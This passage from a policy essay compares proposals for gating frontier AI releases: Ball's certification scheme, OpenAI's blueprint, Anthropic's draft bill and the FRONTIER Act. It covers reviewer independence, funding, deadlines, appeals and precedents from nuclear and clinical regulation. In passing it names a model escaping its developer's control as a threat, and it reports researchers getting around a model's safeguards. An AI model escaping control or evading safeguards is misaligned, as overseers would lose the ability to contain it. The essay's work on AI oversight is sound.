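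The protection also does not cover harms from a developer's own use of its models. If a model escapes during testing and damages another company's systems, that company can sue even if the developer is certified. Ball was right to exclude such harms, but excluding them makes his main incentive weakest for training and internal use.

His scheme still has advantages. He expects private bodies to have more specialized knowledge than a government agency, and competition among them would test different methods. He also argues for regulating companies rather than individual models, because many computing thresholds would not have covered the models that improved through reinforcement learning after their initial training. A gating body should do the same, licensing the company and treating each large training run as a step under that licence.

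### The developers' own proposals

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, the federal evaluator, CAISI, couldn't block a release. If it objected, the developer would only have to publish the findings and its response, and a missed deadline would let the developer go ahead. In the invented case, the evaluation would come too late to affect the training run.

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision later that month. She thinks disclosure before a release and liability after it would work for most risks but are weakest against catastrophes, because a lawsuit doesn't undo one. The deadline rule troubles her more because it removes the check when CAISI is overloaded, and so "inverts the usual precautionary logic". She would match CAISI's funding to its workload, or extend the deadline for a limited time when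 CAISI misses it.

Khan also credits the blueprint with not giving a single government censor the power to block a company's release. But an evaluation isn't a gate if the developer can ignore it or wait until the evaluator runs out of time. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework is in place. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, the state laws would be gone with nothing to replace them.

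Anthropic's proposals go further, at least on paper. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) offers lawmakers several ways to block dangerous models. One would let a government agency act if a developer hadn't completed its reports, if the outside evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if a review found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the fault.

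The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress that autumn is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

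In the invented case, the evaluators would have nothing to report, because an unexplained test score is not an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on the scale the bill covers. This suggests that a judge would rarely hear a case, though it doesn't prove that the limit is too high, since the bill concerns future risk. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

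The FRONTIER Act would let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators also want to let the government block models and to place a legal duty of care on AI companies. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October.

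| Proposal | The next training run | A release the reviewers oppose | If the reviewers don't reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, final stage | Waits for approval | Waits | The developer waits |
| Keep the Future Human | Waits for approval in the top tier; banned above the cap | Waits | The developer waits |
| Ball | Goes ahead; the developer may lose its certificate | Goes ahead, perhaps without liability protection | No certificate, so no protection |
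| OpenAI's blueprint | No review at this point | Goes ahead after the developer publishes the findings | Goes ahead |
| Anthropic's draft bill | No approval needed | Goes ahead unless a judge stops it | Goes ahead |

### Appointment, money and conflicts

A developer that picks its own reviewers can look for lenient ones. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Suppose two of six qualified evaluators are lenient. A developer that chooses freely can use them every time, but if an agency picks an evaluator at random for each review, the chance of getting a lenient one three times in a row is about 4 percent.

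After the Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling, Congress probably can't protect members of a federal body that can block a model from dismissal. Outside evaluators are somewhat better protected, because a president can't fire them, although he can fire the officials who license them. A single fixed term would also help, because a reviewer who can't be reappointed has no reason to please whoever makes the appointments.

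**Funding.** Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator might still favor a developer in the hope of another contract. A better arrangement, which Anthropic also mentions, would be a common fund that all the developers pay into. Congress could set the contributions for several years at a time, so that a developer unhappy with a review couldn't respond by cutting the budget.

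**Conflicts of interest.** Most people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Khan considers a revolving door almost unavoidable and wants recusal rules and cooling-off periods. Ball suggests that reviewers sell their shares in AI companies, that recent industry employees stay off the boards of private regulators, and that the law limit the proportion of staff from industry.

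Rules about reviewers' future jobs should be stricter than rules about their past ones. A former OpenAI engineer can step aside from OpenAI's reviews and still be useful on the others, though she might be too hard on her old employer's rivals. If an engineer hopes to join OpenAI next year, her conflict of interest is harder to manage because she has nothing to disclose. Reviewers should have to wait a year before joining any developer they have reviewed, and the body should pay them during that year.

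### Secret data, deadlines and silence

Reviewers need the developer's unedited reports and its most capable models, and Anthropic would give evaluators both. If a developer refuses to provide data, the gating body should treat the data as missing and delay the next step. Otherwise a developer that withheld its worst results would be better off than one that shared them.

More access also creates more ways for a model to be stolen. A small nonprofit that holds a version without safeguards is an easier target than the developer. Reviewers should therefore do the most sensitive tests on the developer's premises or in a government facility. Some tests of weapons knowledge also require classified information, and Khan points out that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form.

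Suppose an agency can evaluate four models a quarter and developers submit six. Under OpenAI's rule, two models a quarter would be released without a finished evaluation. If a missed deadline instead blocked release, two models a quarter would join a waiting list, which would hold eight after a year.

Neither result is good, but they give developers different incentives. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer in a hurry benefits when the agency is short-staffed. If developers have to wait for the agency before their models can proceed, they have a strong reason to ask Congress for more evaluators.

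### Publication, appeal and dissent

In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop making its evaluations public, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. An evaluator whose right to publish depends on the government's goodwill can lose that right quickly. The law that creates the gating body should require it to publish every request, decision and reason, with a delay for details that would help attackers. The body should write this account itself. OpenAI's blueprint leaves the job to the developer, which would then be summarizing criticism of its own work.

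**Appeal.** Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government must sue and the model stays in use until the government wins, whereas under a consent rule the developer must sue while the model is held back.

The body could be allowed to hold a step for 60 days without a court's approval. After that, the developer could ask a judge to lift the hold, and the body would have to show that the evidence it wants is relevant and possible to produce. The hold would stay in place until the judge ruled. Judges know little about AI, as Ball complains, but a president can't dismiss them.

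Anthropic would require anonymous reporting channels for employees, forbid retaliation for good-faith reports, and ban contracts that prevent reporting. California's SB 53 already contains some protection for whistleblowers. Khan warns that such rules are only as strong as their definitions, and OpenAI's blueprint protects reports of "severe risks" without defining the term. An engineer should be able to tell without a lawyer whether her report is protected. The law should also protect members of the gating body who publish a minority opinion, even if they turn out to be wrong.

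### Objections

A developer that waits for review may lose ground to one that doesn't. Within one country, the same rule can cover every large developer, but foreign competition is much harder to address. Belfield would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. Ball sees no present path to international governance, and argues that chip controls give other countries a reason to build their own chips.

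If a developer took four reviewed steps a year and waited ten days for each, it would lose 40 days, or about 11 percent of the year, assuming it could do nothing else in the meantime. That delay would matter to a country with a two-month lead. If the gate also required good security, it would offset some of the loss by making it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing a model. Security wouldn't fully answer the objection that review erodes a lead, which is the best argument for reviewing only the largest steps.

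**Governments have too little expertise.** Narayanan and colleagues found that most of the five governance proposals they studied depend on skilled staff. Governments pay less than AI companies, and Khan notes that faster hiring rules wouldn't close the gap. But she observes that there are only about five leading developers, so the government might do the reviews itself instead of building an industry of certified assessors. Recruiting the specialists would probably be harder than paying for them. A hundred specialists at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, half of the roughly $100 million a year that Khan says one House draft implies for CAISI.

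Review delays useful systems, such as a model that could help design a vaccine, but a narrow scope limits the harm. Anthropic's rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so most start-ups would not face review.

Governments without a gate may also cause worse delays. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic suspended the model for every customer, including Americans, until 1 July. According to the Center for AI Safety, the government reportedly acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. A review before release might have found the same weakness, and delaying the release at that point would not have interrupted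 anyone's work.

A regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it regulates. CAISI would develop its test methods with the companies it measures, and Khan warns that this could give industry preferences the authority of a government judgment. She proposes letting companies advise while the agency publishes the methods, has outsiders check them and keeps the final say. This is sensible, but the companies also helped shape the options before Congress, since OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote one of the leading proposals.

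The government can also have an interest in speed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, whose purpose includes keeping the United States in the lead. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), its head, Jay Clayton, promised that the government would be "the cop on the beat" and also said it was "not holding people back". The old Atomic Energy Commission likewise had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. A gating body should sit outside any office whose success depends on staying ahead of competitors.

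A body that can stop any large AI project puts a lot of power in a few hands, and they could use it to punish a company for its politics. The administration barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and restricted its models in June. Both decisions may have been justified, but the public had no published standard to compare them with. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold all models of equal ability to the same standard and act only on violations listed in the law. Under Anthropic's draft bill, no official could have suspended Fable without going to a judge.

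Each of these safeguards also makes it harder to stop a dangerous model. The 60-day hold is a compromise that lets reviewers act on a doubt but not delay a company indefinitely without defending their reasons. The present arrangement also concentrates power, since a few chief executives make these decisions and the people exposed to the risk can't appeal.

### Features, precedents and what AI has

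| Feature | Clinical or nuclear precedent | Does any AI arrangement have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The next step waits for outside consent | Four regulatory hold points at Darlington | Only China, for many public launches; not for training |
| Outsiders see nearly everything insiders see | A data monitoring committee's unblinded results | Partly: METR at Anthropic |
| Somebody other than the developer chooses the reviewers | NRC inspectors | Partly: the European Commission can test a model itself |
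| Reviewers' income doesn't come from the developer | Public officials at the Canadian regulator | Partly: Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI |
| Disagreement must reach senior people by a deadline | Constellation's 24-hour rule | No; OpenAI commits only to documenting its group's advice |
| Somebody can reverse the manager's decision | Constellation's site vice president | Yes: the safety committee of OpenAI's board |
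| Reviewers fix the limits before they see the results | Boundaries for stopping a trial early | Partly: developers' capability thresholds, mostly in words |
| Consent comes with conditions | Darlington Unit 3's limit of 80 days at full power | Partly: OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cyber functions only to selected testers |
| An authority can stop work already under way | FDA's clinical hold | Partly: the US order on Fable; the European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model |
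| The reviewing body publishes its decisions | Canada's consent letters | Partly: METR can publish its findings on Anthropic without approval |
| Dissenters have a protected route | The right of five senior staff at Constellation to send a letter | Partly: whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 |
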